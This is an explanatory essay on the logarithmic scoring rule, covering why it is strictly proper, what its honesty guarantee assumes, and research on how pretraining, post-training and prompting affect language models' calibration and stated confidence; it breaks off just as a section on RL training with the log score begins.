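# Does the logarithmic score make AI systems report probabilities truthfully?

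## The logarithmic score and what its guarantee assumes

The logarithmic score is a rule for grading probability forecasts. A forecaster gives a probability to each possible outcome, and the score is the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurs. With natural logarithms, a forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance scores ln 0.7, about −0.357, if it rains, and ln 0.3, about −1.204, if it doesn't. Higher scores are better, and the maximum is 0, which a forecaster reaches only by giving 100% to the outcome that occurs. Machine-learning researchers usually reverse the sign and call the result log loss, which they try to minimize.

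The logarithmic score is valued because of a theorem that a forecaster maximizes its expected score only by stating the probabilities it actually holds. This makes the score attractive to people who build AI systems. A language model can state the probability that its own answer is correct, called its stated confidence, and people who rely on the answer want that number to be informative. If developers reward a model with the log score of its stated confidence, will that number be truthful?

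The theorem is sound, and its proof takes a few lines, but it applies to a trained model only if six assumptions about the reporter, the event and the scorer hold. Any of them can fail in a particular training run. Someone who knows how the developers set up the training can usually check whether they hold.

### Scores that reward honesty

A scoring rule assigns a number to a forecast and the outcome that occurred. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat the number as a reward. They call a rule proper if a forecaster maximizes its expected reward by reporting its own probabilities, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected reward.

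A score can be proper without being strictly proper. Suppose a forecaster earns 1 point when the outcome it called most likely occurs and 0 otherwise. This zero-one score is proper, since no report has a higher expected score than the honest one. But a forecaster who thinks rain is 70% likely expects the same 0.7 points from reporting 51%, 70% or 99%, so it has a reason to call rain the more likely outcome but no reason to report 70% in particular.

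The log score is strictly proper, and the reason is Gibbs' inequality, which dates from the nineteenth century. Let the forecaster's own probabilities for the outcomes be p₁, p₂ and so on, and let its report be q₁, q₂ and so on. Its expected log score is the sum of pᵢ ln qᵢ over all outcomes. The inequality is

Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ ≤ Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, with equality only when qᵢ = pᵢ for every i.

The proof rests on one fact about the natural logarithm: ln x ≤ x − 1 for every positive x, with equality only at x = 1. (The straight line x − 1 touches the curve of ln x at that point, and the curve bends downward everywhere.) Consider first only the outcomes for which pᵢ is above zero, and put qᵢ/pᵢ in place of x:

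Σ pᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) ≤ Σ pᵢ(qᵢ/pᵢ − 1) = Σ qᵢ − Σ pᵢ ≤ 1 − 1 = 0.

The last step is an inequality because the outcomes left out of the sum may have positive reported probability. Splitting the logarithm on the left gives the result. Equality requires qᵢ = pᵢ for every outcome in the sum. Those qᵢ then add up to 1, so qᵢ is 0 for every other outcome.

An outcome with pᵢ = 0 adds nothing to the expected score, whatever the report. By convention, 0 ln 0 counts as 0, because x ln x approaches 0 as x does. If the forecaster reports qᵢ = 0 for an outcome with pᵢ > 0, its expected score is minus infinity, so the inequality holds strictly.

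With only two outcomes, calculus gives the same answer. The Book of Statistical Proofs' *Log probability is strictly proper scoring rule* differentiates p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q) with respect to q. The derivative is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = p. The second derivative is negative, so that point is the unique maximum.

Reporting q instead of the true distribution p lowers the expected log score by Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ), the difference between the two sides of Gibbs' inequality. This quantity is called the KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence. Even an honest forecaster expects a loss of −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, the entropy of the distribution, which is zero when the outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. Computational Complexity (2005), a blog on theoretical computer science, points out that entropy is the lowest expected log loss a weatherman could achieve.

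*In favor of logarithmic scoring* (McCutcheon, 2019) expresses the same quantities in bits, using base-2 logarithms. A weatherman who gives rain a probability of 1/4 learns 2 bits if it rains, because his probability for rain doubles twice to reach 1. If the day stays dry, he learns only about 0.415 bits. In either case, his log loss is the information he lacked when he made the forecast.

### A worked example, and two other scores

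If a forecaster assigns an event a probability of 0.7 and reports 0.7, its expected log score is 0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3 = −0.611. If it reports 0.9 instead, its expected score falls to 0.7 ln 0.9 + 0.3 ln 0.1 = −0.765. The difference of 0.154 equals the KL divergence, 0.7 ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.1).

Two other scores are useful for comparison. The linear score uses the probability itself instead of its logarithm. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome coded as 0 or 1, so lower is better. All expected scores below are for a forecaster whose own probability is 0.7.

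| Report | Expected log score (higher is better) | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected linear score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.693 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 0.7 | −0.611 | 0.210 | 0.580 |
| 0.9 | −0.765 | 0.250 | 0.660 |
| 0.99 | −1.389 | 0.294 | 0.696 |
| 1 | −∞ | 0.300 | 0.700 |

The linear score is a bad choice, though it seems a natural one, because it rewards exaggeration. If a forecaster believes an event has probability 0.7 and reports q, the expected score is 0.3 + 0.4q, which is highest at q = 1. In general, forecasters maximize their expected score by reporting 1 for any event they think more likely than not and 0 for any event they think less likely than not. Smaller exaggerations also improve the expected score. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Seiringer and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of a forecaster who believes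 0.6 and reports 0.65. Under absolute error, which is one minus the linear score, this lowers the expected penalty from 0.48 to 0.47. Under the Brier score, it raises the expected penalty from 0.24 to 0.2425.

The linear score has the same defect for forecasts of continuous quantities. Gneiting and Raftery give the example of a forecaster whose belief about some quantity is a standard bell curve centred on zero. The forecaster can expect a higher score for claiming that the value lies in a narrow band around zero, with every point in the band equally likely, than for reporting the bell curve.

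The Brier score is strictly proper. Its expected value is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², where p is the forecaster's belief and q is the report, so the expected penalty for a misreport is the square of its size, in either direction. The log score's penalty is asymmetric. With a belief of 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.154 for overstating by 0.2 and 0.082 for understating by 0.2, and it grows without bound as the report approaches certainty. The Alignment Forum's wiki notes that forecasters under the log score may feel tempted to err on the side of caution for this reason. A forecaster who maximises its expected score has no reason to do so, since erring towards caution also lowers that score, but people do not always maximise their expected score.

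### Where the theory came from, and what is special about the logarithm

Gneiting and Raftery trace the log score back at least to a 1952 paper by the statistician I. J. Good. In 1956 the computer scientist John McCarthy asked how to pay a weatherman for his advice. In a letter about that work, McCarthy (1981) recalled that the first problem was to motivate the weatherman to tell "his actual subjective probabilities", and that this "puts a certain requirement on the payoff rule". McCarthy also wanted the weatherman to run any experiments his client would have thought worth the cost. Properness alone does not ensure this, because it gives the weatherman an incentive to report the belief he has, even if he did little work to form it.

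The requirement on the payoff rule has a simple geometry, which McCarthy characterised for finite sets of outcomes and Leonard Savage developed in 1971 as part of a theory of subjective probability. For an event that either happens or does not, an honest forecaster's expected reward can be plotted as a curve against its belief p. For the log score the curve is U-shaped, falling from 0 at p = 0 to −0.693 at p = 0.5 and rising back to 0 at p = 1. If the forecaster instead gives a fixed report q whatever it believes, its expected reward plotted against p is a straight line, which meets the curve at p = q, where the report is honest. The score is proper if no such line rises above the curve, so each line must be a tangent. The vertical gap between the curve and the tangent is the expected reward lost by misreporting, which equals the KL divergence for the log score and the squared difference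 between p and q for the Brier score. The linear score is not proper because its lines cross its curve.

Conversely, any bounded, strictly convex curve yields a strictly proper score from its tangents, so there are infinitely many such scores. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) describes how others extended McCarthy's result to continuous quantities, and how Gneiting and Raftery (2007) then gave a characterisation for general probability spaces. By 2007, meteorologists, economists and psychologists had been using such scores for decades.

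One reason to choose the log score from the many strictly proper scores is that it depends only on the probability given to what happened. In *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures* (1966), Shuford, Albert and Massengill looked for ways to mark students who answer test questions with probabilities. They found that when a question has three or more possible answers, the log score is the only strictly proper score with this property, apart from versions of it multiplied by a positive constant or with an added term that does not depend on the report.

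McCutcheon gives a short version of the argument. Let f(x) be the score for having given probability x to the outcome that occurred. With three outcomes, a forecaster who believes the probabilities are p₁, p₂, p₃ and reports q₁, q₂, q₃ expects a score of p₁f(q₁) + p₂f(q₂) + p₃f(q₃), where the reports must add up to 1. If honesty is best, the forecaster must gain nothing by shifting a little probability from one outcome to another at the honest report, so p₁f′(p₁) = p₂f′(p₂) = p₃f′(p₃). This can hold for every possible belief only if x f′(x) is the same number for all x, which means f(x) is a constant multiple of ln x, plus a constant. McCutcheon also showed that the result holds without assuming that f has a derivative.

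The argument fails when there are only two outcomes, because the condition is then just p f′(p) = (1 − p) f′(1 − p). Many functions satisfy it, including the Brier score's −(1 − x)².

It is debatable whether this property is a virtue. McCutcheon argues for it with an example in which someone tosses a coin and rolls a die only if the coin lands tails. Both have unknown bias. Amy and Beatrice both give heads 0.7, but Amy thinks the die has a one-in-three chance of showing six and Beatrice thinks one in two. The coin lands heads. Under the Brier score for three outcomes, Amy does worse, with 0.14 against Beatrice's 0.135, although nobody rolled the die and it is hard to see what Amy did wrong. Against it, Gneiting and Raftery report that atmospheric scientists have argued for scores that give credit for near misses. The log score cannot do this, so a forecaster who put most of its probability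 one degree away from the true temperature fares no better than one who put it twenty degrees away.

The dispute hardly matters for a model's stated confidence, because an answer is either right or wrong, and with only two outcomes the Brier score also depends only on the probability given to what happened. The practical difference is that the Brier score limits the penalty for a mistake and the log score does not. Shuford and his colleagues saw this problem and asked, in a passage McCutcheon quotes, "how can one give a student a score of minus infinity?" The economist Reinhard Selten objected in 1998 that the log score makes it unforgivable to call a very improbable event impossible. McCutcheon replies that an infinite penalty is easy to avoid. A forecaster who gives one chance in a trillion to something that then happens loses only about 40 bits, and one who says zero has offered to take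 any bet against the event at any odds. This is a fair answer to the philosophical objection, but it is less reassuring to an engineer whose training run contains a few confident mistakes.

### Honest reports and calibrated reports

Gibbs' inequality concerns honest reports, which equal the probability the reporter itself holds. Researchers who test language models seldom have access to any such probability, so they usually measure calibration instead. Reports are calibrated if they match frequencies, so that about 70% of the answers given a probability of 70% are right.

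Neither calibration nor honesty implies the other. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, half of them easy, where it has a 90% chance of being right, and half hard, where it has a 50% chance. Overall it is right 70% of the time. If it states 70% for every answer, its reports are perfectly calibrated, but none of them is honest if it believes its chances are 90% on the easy questions and 50% on the hard ones. Climatological weather forecasts are similar, since they give the historical frequency of rain for the date and ignore current conditions. Gneiting and Raftery describe such forecasts as calibrated by construction but often lacking in sharpness, meaning that they spread their probability too widely. A model that believes it has a 90% chance on every question, and reports that, is honest but badly calibrated because its beliefs are wrong.

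Studies in this field often use two measures, expected calibration error (ECE) and the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). ECE is the gap between average confidence and accuracy within groups of answers with similar stated confidence, averaged across groups and weighted by group size. Lower is better. AUROC is the chance that a random correct answer got higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

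Apart from sampling noise, the model that always gives 70% has an ECE of 0, an AUROC of 0.5 and an average log score of −0.611. If it gives 90% on the easy questions and 50% on the hard ones, its ECE is still 0, but its AUROC rises to 0.74 and its log score to −0.509. The overconfident model that always gives 90% has an ECE of 0.2, an AUROC of 0.5 and a log score of −0.765. The log score depends on both calibration and how well the model separates easy questions from hard ones. ECE measures only calibration, and AUROC measures only separation because it depends only on the order of the probabilities.

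A low ECE is therefore weak evidence of honesty and a poor thing to reward. Wu (2025) points out in *Trustworthy AI*, a dissertation on proper scoring rules, that a predictor can lower its expected ECE on a sample by misreporting. On the 1,000 questions, the model that always states 70% has an expected measured ECE of about 1.0 percentage points, because of chance variation in how many answers are right. The honest model, which states 90% and 50%, has a slightly worse expected ECE of about 1.4 points, because each of its groups is half as large and therefore noisier.

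### What the guarantee assumes

Gibbs' inequality is a statement about numbers. To conclude from it that a reporter will be truthful, we need the following assumptions, each of which corresponds to a part of the proof.

| No. | Assumption | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The reporter holds a probability for the event. | There is a p with which to compare the report q. |
| 2 | The reporter maximises its expected score and nothing else. | It ranks reports by Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ. |
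| 3 | The reporter cannot influence the event. | p stays the same whatever q is. |
| 4 | The scorer applies the score exactly as written. | The reward is ln qᵢ and not some other function of q. |
| 5 | The scorer judges the outcome correctly. | The i that fixes the reward is the outcome that occurred. |
| 6 | The reporter makes each report once, and the scorer scores it on its own. | No other report, and no rival's report, enters the sum. |

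A reporter that cares only about its score can still violate Assumption 2 if it is not neutral about risk. Suppose a reporter that likes long shots values a score s at e^s. Since e^(ln q) = q, this reporter in effect maximizes the linear score, and with a belief of 0.7 its best report is 1. With the same belief, a cautious reporter that values s at −e^(−s) does best to report about 0.60. *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* stresses that one has to know everything that drives an agent's attitude to uncertainty before using a proper score to elicit its belief. The words "and nothing else" in Assumption 2 also exclude any second reward that depends on the reported probability.

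Assumption 3 fails when a forecast helps bring about what it predicts or when a model can decide to give a wrong answer.

The fourth assumption tolerates some changes. The scorer may use another base for the logarithm, multiply the score by a positive constant, or add an amount that does not depend on the report. Other changes that look just as harmless destroy the guarantee, including a common precaution, capping the penalty for confident errors. Another example is the skill score used in weather forecasting, which expresses a forecaster's advantage over a reference forecast as a share of the greatest advantage possible. Gneiting and Raftery warn that such scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. Suppose the reference is a 30% chance of rain and the forecaster believes 50%. On a single forecast, the log version of the skill score divides the forecaster's log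 score by 1.204 if it rains and by 0.357 if it does not. The log score therefore counts more than three times as much on a dry day as on a rainy one, and the forecaster does best by reporting about 23% instead of 50%. The advantage of such hedging can fade as forecasts accumulate, as the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 for the skill score based on the Brier score.

A different version of the problem arose in a 2005 forecasting competition in Southampton, where the organisers applied the log score for continuous quantities to discrete target values. Gneiting and Raftery recount that this mismatch encourages forecasters to put artificially high spikes of probability density on the exact target values.

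Assumption 5 fails when the judge makes mistakes. Suppose the judge marks one answer in ten wrongly, at random. A reporter that thinks its answer has a 0.7 probability of being right should then report 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, the probability that the answer will be marked right. The theorem still applies, but to the judge's verdict rather than to whether the answer is right. If the judge's mistakes are systematic, the reports will be biased in the same way. For example, if the judge favors long, fluent answers, the reporter will report higher probabilities for them.

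Adding up scores over many separate questions does not violate Assumption 6, since a sum of strictly proper scores is strictly proper as long as no report affects the score on another question. A prize for the highest total violates it, because the reporter is then rewarded for beating its rivals rather than for scoring well.

The remaining assumption, Assumption 1, is rarely questioned in a human forecaster but is the hardest to check in a language model. Proper scores do give a reporter some incentive to state consistent probabilities. Suppose a model states 60% when asked whether an answer is right and, asked separately, 60% that it is wrong. Its combined log loss is 1.427 whether the answer is right or wrong, while stating 50% both times would have given a loss of 1.386. Predd and colleagues proved that, under any continuous, strictly proper score, for any set of forecasts that violates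 the laws of probability, some set that obeys them scores better in every possible case. Enough training on such a score should therefore push a model towards numbers that obey these laws, but those numbers may still not match anything the model uses when it produces its answers.

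## What next-token training does for a model's stated confidence

Developers already train large language models with the log score. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model receives a vast amount of text, written mostly by people, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The training algorithm adjusts the model to lower its average log loss on the tokens that did come next. A model that has had only this training is called a base model.

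Pretraining fits most of the six assumptions well. The text exists before the model makes its prediction, so the prediction cannot influence it. Nobody has to judge which token came next, and the loss is exactly the logarithmic score. However, the model is predicting which token appears in a text, not whether an answer is true. Getting from a good prediction of text to a truthful statement of confidence takes two further steps.

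### From tokens to answers, and from answers to stated numbers

The first difficulty is that the same answer can be worded in many ways. The probability a model gives to an answer is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that express it. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and gives probability 0.5 to the reply "Paris" and 0.3 to "It's Paris". The 0.3 is a product of token probabilities, for example 0.4 for starting with "It's" and 0.75 for continuing with "Paris". Both replies mean the same thing, so the model gives this answer a probability of at least 0.8. Someone who looked only at the probability of "Paris" as the first token would put it at 0.5.

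The second difficulty is that pretraining treats the number in a reply such as "Paris. Confidence: 90%" as text like any other. Suppose that people who answer a certain kind of question write "90%" six times in ten and "60%" four times in ten. The average log loss is lowest, at 0.67, when the model gives "90%" a probability of 0.6 and "60%" a probability of 0.4. This is true even if the model's own answers to such questions are right only half the time. A model that gave "50%" a probability of 0.98, and 0.01 to each of the other two numbers, would state its accuracy correctly but have an average loss of 4.61.

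Pretraining teaches a model to write the confidence a human author would have written. That number doesn't report the model's own chance of being right, but it may be informative, since people tend to write lower numbers for harder questions, and some of those questions will be hard for the model too. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) cites an observation by Stephanie Lin and colleagues that a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person.

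### Base models are calibrated, and later training often weakens this

Researchers first looked for calibration in multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, which avoid the problem of wording. One token can hold the whole answer, so the model's probabilities for A, B, C and D are already probabilities for answers. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that larger models were better calibrated on such questions. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) also provides early evidence that base models are calibrated in their next-token predictions.

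Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) later extended this to open-ended questions in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They asked a model each question 50 times and grouped the replies by meaning, using a second language model when simple text matching was not enough. They took the share of replies in the largest group as the model's confidence and checked whether that group's answer was right. If 35 of the 50 replies mean "Paris", the confidence is 70%. They ran more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions.

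Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a word or a full sentence. Size mattered little, and some models with fewer than a billion parameters were well calibrated. More accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones, which is possible because a model that is often wrong can still give answers in proportion to their chance of being correct.

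Models with further training did worse, and their errors were mostly overconfident. The cleanest comparison used three versions of Mistral-7B. The base version was well calibrated, and so was a version that developers had trained further to imitate example conversations, which also minimizes log loss on text. The third version was badly calibrated. It had also gone through direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred replies more likely relative to rejected ones and does not use a proper loss.

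The linear score from the previous section helps explain why. Suppose developers use reinforcement learning (RL), which makes outputs with higher reward more likely, and give a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected reward on a question is the probability that the model gives to the right answer, which is its linear score. If one answer has a 70% chance of being right and another has 30%, a model that gives them in those proportions gets an average reward of 0.58, while a model that always gives the first gets 0.70. RL therefore pushes the model to put all its probability on one answer. Its replies become more accurate, but how often they agree no longer shows how likely they are to be right.

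Post-training can make a model's calibration much worse. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 25% for a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on example conversations and then with DPO, and 21% for GPT-4o. Using a pretrained model as a reference reduced these errors to about 5% and 7%. The reference for GPT-4o was Gemma-3-12B, a small model from another company, so base models evidently retain useful information about which answers are likely to be right.

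Further training does not always worsen calibration. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) tested models that handle both images and text on questions about pictures, before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning improved calibration on more datasets than it worsened. The effect probably depends on the loss that developers use in the later stage and how well the data from that stage match the test.

### Why minimizing log loss can produce calibration

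Gibbs' inequality does not by itself explain why base models are calibrated. It shows that the true probabilities have the lowest expected log loss, but no language model reaches that minimum. A model could fall short of it in ways that would leave it badly calibrated.

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, give an example in which minimizing log loss doesn't produce calibrated predictions. Half the cases have label 0, with x spread evenly between −3 and 1, and half have label 1, with x spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of label 1 is 0 when x is below −1, one half when x is between −1 and 1, and 1 when x is above 1. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, can fit only a smooth S-shaped curve to these steps. The curve with the lowest log loss predicts about 70% at x = 0.58, where the true figure is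 50%. Logistic regression could also predict 50% everywhere, which would be perfectly calibrated but have a higher log loss.

A predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no rule of the form "replace this probability with that one" lowers its expected loss. Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 0.7 on a group of questions, and only 60% of those answers are right. Changing 0.7 to 0.6 throughout the group would lower the average log loss there by 0.6 ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.3) = 0.023, which is a KL divergence. If 70% of the answers were right, Gibbs' inequality implies that any other number would raise the loss. The equivalence holds for every strictly proper loss, and a calibrated predictor may still be far from the best possible one.

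Błasiok and colleagues also proved an approximate version, in which a predictor is close to calibrated if and only if no gradual relabeling would lower its loss by much. They argue that large neural networks should meet this condition. A few extra layers can carry out a relabeling, so a well-trained network has probably already made any such correction that would lower its loss substantially. Logistic regression cannot make these corrections because its curve has a fixed shape.

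The loss that matters here is the loss on new data. Developers of earlier image classifiers wanted as many correct labels as possible, so they trained on small datasets until the classifiers fitted almost every example, and kept going even when the loss on new images rose. Those classifiers were often overconfident. Language models learn from so much text, often seeing each passage only once, that lowering the training loss is nearly the same as lowering the loss on new text.

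Correcting an answer's probability is harder for a language model because the correction has to begin with the first token. To reduce the total probability of "Paris" from 0.7 to 0.6, the model must lower the probability of each opening that could lead to "Paris", by an amount that depends on how likely that opening is to end there. It can do this only if it can estimate its own final answer before it starts writing. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is calibrated by meaning exactly when no correction of this kind would improve its score, and that a small circuit can make the corrections given such estimates. They assumed, but did not prove, that pretraining finds corrections that are easy to learn.

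If this account is right, chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, should worsen calibration on hard mathematics problems, because the model has no good estimate of its final answer until it has done the work. In the experiments, base models that were calibrated on mathematics problems when answering at once did become underconfident when they reasoned first. On school problems, the most common answer among the 50 replies was almost always right, but it often had only a modest lead, for example 30 replies out of 50.

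Nakkiran and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by training small add-ons to base models of five sizes. Each add-on had to predict, from the question alone, how the model's answers would be distributed. The model was well calibrated where this was easy to learn, but not where it was hard.

The account also requires the test questions to resemble the training text. It does not predict calibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. If most people who write about a subject repeat the same mistake, a model that predicts their text well will give the mistake a high probability. Nakkiran and colleagues also left stated confidence out of the account. When a model writes "90%", the account implies only that the model should be calibrated about which number comes next in texts like those it learned from.

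### Showing the model its log scores

If pretraining doesn't make stated confidence truthful, the easiest remedy is to change the prompt. In *REHEARSE*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) do this without changing the model's parameters. They let the model play a game scored by the log rule and then show it the record of the game before each new question.

The game has 50 rounds. In each round the model answers a TruthfulQA question with four options and states a confidence c between 25%, the chance of guessing right, and 99%. It scores log₂(4c) if the answer is right and log₂(4(1 − c)/3) if it is wrong. These are the log scores of c and 1 − c, with constants added so that a guess reported at 25% scores 0 either way. The rule remains strictly proper. Fang and colleagues multiply the scores by 30 to make them easier to read. At 90% confidence, a right answer gains 55 points and a wrong one loses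 87. At 99%, a right answer gains only 60 points and a wrong one loses 187.

The record lists the model's answer, its confidence, the correct answer and the score for every round, along with running totals. It also includes a plain-language verdict on the model, which is "currently overconfident" if its average confidence so far exceeds its accuracy by more than five percentage points. At test time the prompt contains this record, the new question and the instruction "Let's think step by step", which triggers chain-of-thought reasoning.

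Fang and colleagues tested this on four models, using questions from three benchmarks covering academic subjects, trivia and school mathematics. They also tried each component alone. The averages were as follows.

| What the prompt adds | Accuracy | ECE (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.635 | 0.311 | 0.641 |
| Record of the game | 0.626 | 0.279 | 0.658 |
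| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.778 | 0.166 | 0.692 |
| Both | 0.774 | 0.130 | 0.677 |

The full method cuts ECE by 58%, mostly through the reasoning. The game alone lowers ECE by 0.032, and adding it to the reasoning lowers ECE by 0.036. Reasoning helps largely because it makes the answers better. On school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B was right 12.8% of the time with an ECE of 0.833, so its stated confidence averaged about 96%. With step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose to 85.1% and ECE fell to 0.133, although average stated confidence hardly changed and was, if anything, slightly higher.

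Adding the game to the reasoning lowered average AUROC slightly, so the record did not help the models tell their right answers from their wrong ones. It seems mainly to lower stated confidence that is too high. Calibration improved most for overconfident models and only a little for o3-mini, which was already fairly well calibrated. The game's length made little consistent difference, and on school mathematics Llama-3.1-8B had a lower ECE with a game of ten rounds than with one of 50.

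Fang and colleagues ran a comparison that is relevant to whether the models responded to the log score's incentive or only to being told they were overconfident, though they interpreted it differently. They replaced the log rule with a symmetric rule that adds c − 0.25 to the score for a right answer and subtracts the same amount for a wrong one. This rule is not strictly proper, although they describe it that way. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, the expected score is (2p − 1)(c − 0.25). This is a straight line in c, so the rule has the same defect as the linear score. The best report is 99% whenever p is above one half and 25% whenever it is below.

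The log rule rewards honesty and the other rule rewards exaggeration, so a model that was maximizing its score would behave very differently under the two, but the results hardly differed. Fang and colleagues say the log rule did better in 11 of 16 comparisons of models, benchmarks and measures (the averages they list favor it in 13), but the average difference in ECE was only 0.011, well within the variation between runs. Most likely, the models used the record as information about their past errors, and the score had little effect. REHEARSE is thus a useful way to reduce overconfidence, but it provides no evidence for the guarantee, because nothing in it makes a model maximize the score (Assumption 2).

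### Is there one probability to report?

An honest report has to match a probability the reporter holds. For a language model, that probability could be the number it states, the probability it gives to the token "Yes" when asked whether its answer is right, the share of its repeated answers that agree, or the odds at which it would accept a bet. If these differ, it is unclear which one an honest model should report.

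Token probabilities and stated confidence differ in some models. *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (2024) compared them in two early OpenAI models, on common and rare questions. On the rare questions, confidence measured by token probabilities fell very low, in line with the models' poor results, but stated confidence remained too high.

Keeling and Street ask whether any of these measures tracks a credence, or degree of belief. They find it plausible that language models have credences but consider the evidence inconclusive. Probes, small networks trained on a model's internal activity, can tell true statements from false ones better than chance. This shows that the activity contains information about truth, but not that it contains anything like a degree of confidence.

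Keeling and Street also argue that each measure could miss a credence even if one exists. Stated confidence comes from random sampling, so a model may write "90%" on one occasion and "60%" on the next. Agreement across samples depends on temperature, a setting users can change. If two answers have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 at the normal temperature of 1, the first rises to about 0.84 at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to about 0.60 at a temperature of 2, though the model is the same. They accept that a temperature of 1 is a natural choice because it matches training, but they see no established reason why the resulting frequencies should equal credences.

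Wording is also a problem for token probabilities, because a model can give the same answer in different words. We should add the probabilities of "Yes", "yes", "sure" and "absolutely", then divide by the total for all affirmative and negative replies. But there is no obvious way to combine a 70% chance of saying "Yes" with a 12% chance of saying "probably". Rephrasing the question can also change all these figures.

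These objections show that no single measure directly reveals a credence. The measures may still be related, and more recent studies have tested how well they agree.

One test is whether a model's stated probabilities obey the laws of probability. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models about future stock returns, putting each question in a separate session. One model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighboring ranges of returns, which sum to 0.7833, but gave 0.8167 to the two ranges combined. Someone who could bet at these odds could buy a bet on each range, sell a bet on the combined range and profit whatever happened. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Andrews and Sarkar measured each model's incoherence by the largest profit that bets could guarantee per dollar staked. It ranged from about 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B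 to about 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2.

More coherent models also tended to be more accurate, but coherence was fragile even in GPT-OSS-120B, the model that Andrews and Sarkar studied most closely. Giving it a relevant news headline made its probabilities less coherent, and irrelevant details in the prompt could raise the guaranteed profit about tenfold. We'd expect this if no part of training had scored its answers to related questions together against the facts. A strictly proper score on those answers would penalize every such inconsistency, as the previous section explained, but pretraining scores only the text.

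A second test compares what a model states with what it does. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of patients and asked for the probability of a disease. In a separate session, they asked the same models to make a clinical decision. If the stated probability contained everything the model used, the decisions would not help predict which patients were ill among those with the same stated probability. The decisions did help, so the stated probabilities left out information the models used. For the strongest models, the decisions added only a little.

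Yamin and colleagues chose this test partly because they could not rely on a scoring rule. Experimenters who pay people by a proper score can assume that people want more money. A similar assumption is much harder to justify for a language model, which a promise of reward in a prompt may not motivate at all. The test works without assuming what the model wants, but passing it doesn't prove honesty, because an agent that states random numbers and acts at random would also pass.

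The strongest evidence that models act on a single probability comes from *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026). Smolin and Wilder asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a hidden-role party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for probabilities and others for decisions or bets. A bet that gains two points if an event happens and loses one if it doesn't is worth taking when the event's probability is above one third. A model that acts on a single probability should therefore take this bet in the same cases in which it acts when told to act if the probability is above 33%.

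Smolin and Wilder then inferred one number per case from some of a model's replies and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, and adding a second inferred number did not improve them. A single stated probability was almost as useful as all the other replies together, giving more than 90% of the predictive power above chance in the best models. Weaker models were less consistent, and many required a higher probability to place a bet than to take an equivalent action described differently. Such effects were largely absent in the strongest model.

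These results are compatible with the Dutch books, because a model's numbers can predict its choices well and still fail to add up exactly. The guaranteed profit against the most coherent model was only a fifth of a cent per dollar. The results also don't settle whether models have confidence in the philosophical sense. Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute confidence to models mean an internal state that causes behavior, while Smolin and Wilder claim only that one number predicts behavior well. This weaker claim provides much of what Assumption 1 needs, since Gibbs' inequality requires only a probability by which the reporter ranks its possible reports. But none of these studies rewarded the models for what they stated, so they don't show whether a capable model would use the same probability to choose a report under a score.

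That probability also depends on what the model has just written. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each case several times and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers for a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Two copies of one model can therefore assign different probabilities to the same event, and each can report its own truthfully. When developers score a confidence stated after a chain of reasoning, the relevant probability is the one the model assigns at the end of that chain.

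## Rewarding stated confidence in answers that are already fixed

Besides describing the log score to a model in a prompt, researchers can train the model to maximize it. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) did this with RL, using the log score of the model's stated confidence as the reward. The experiment is the most direct test of the guarantee on a language model, because its setup meets or nearly meets most of the assumptions.

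### How the training works

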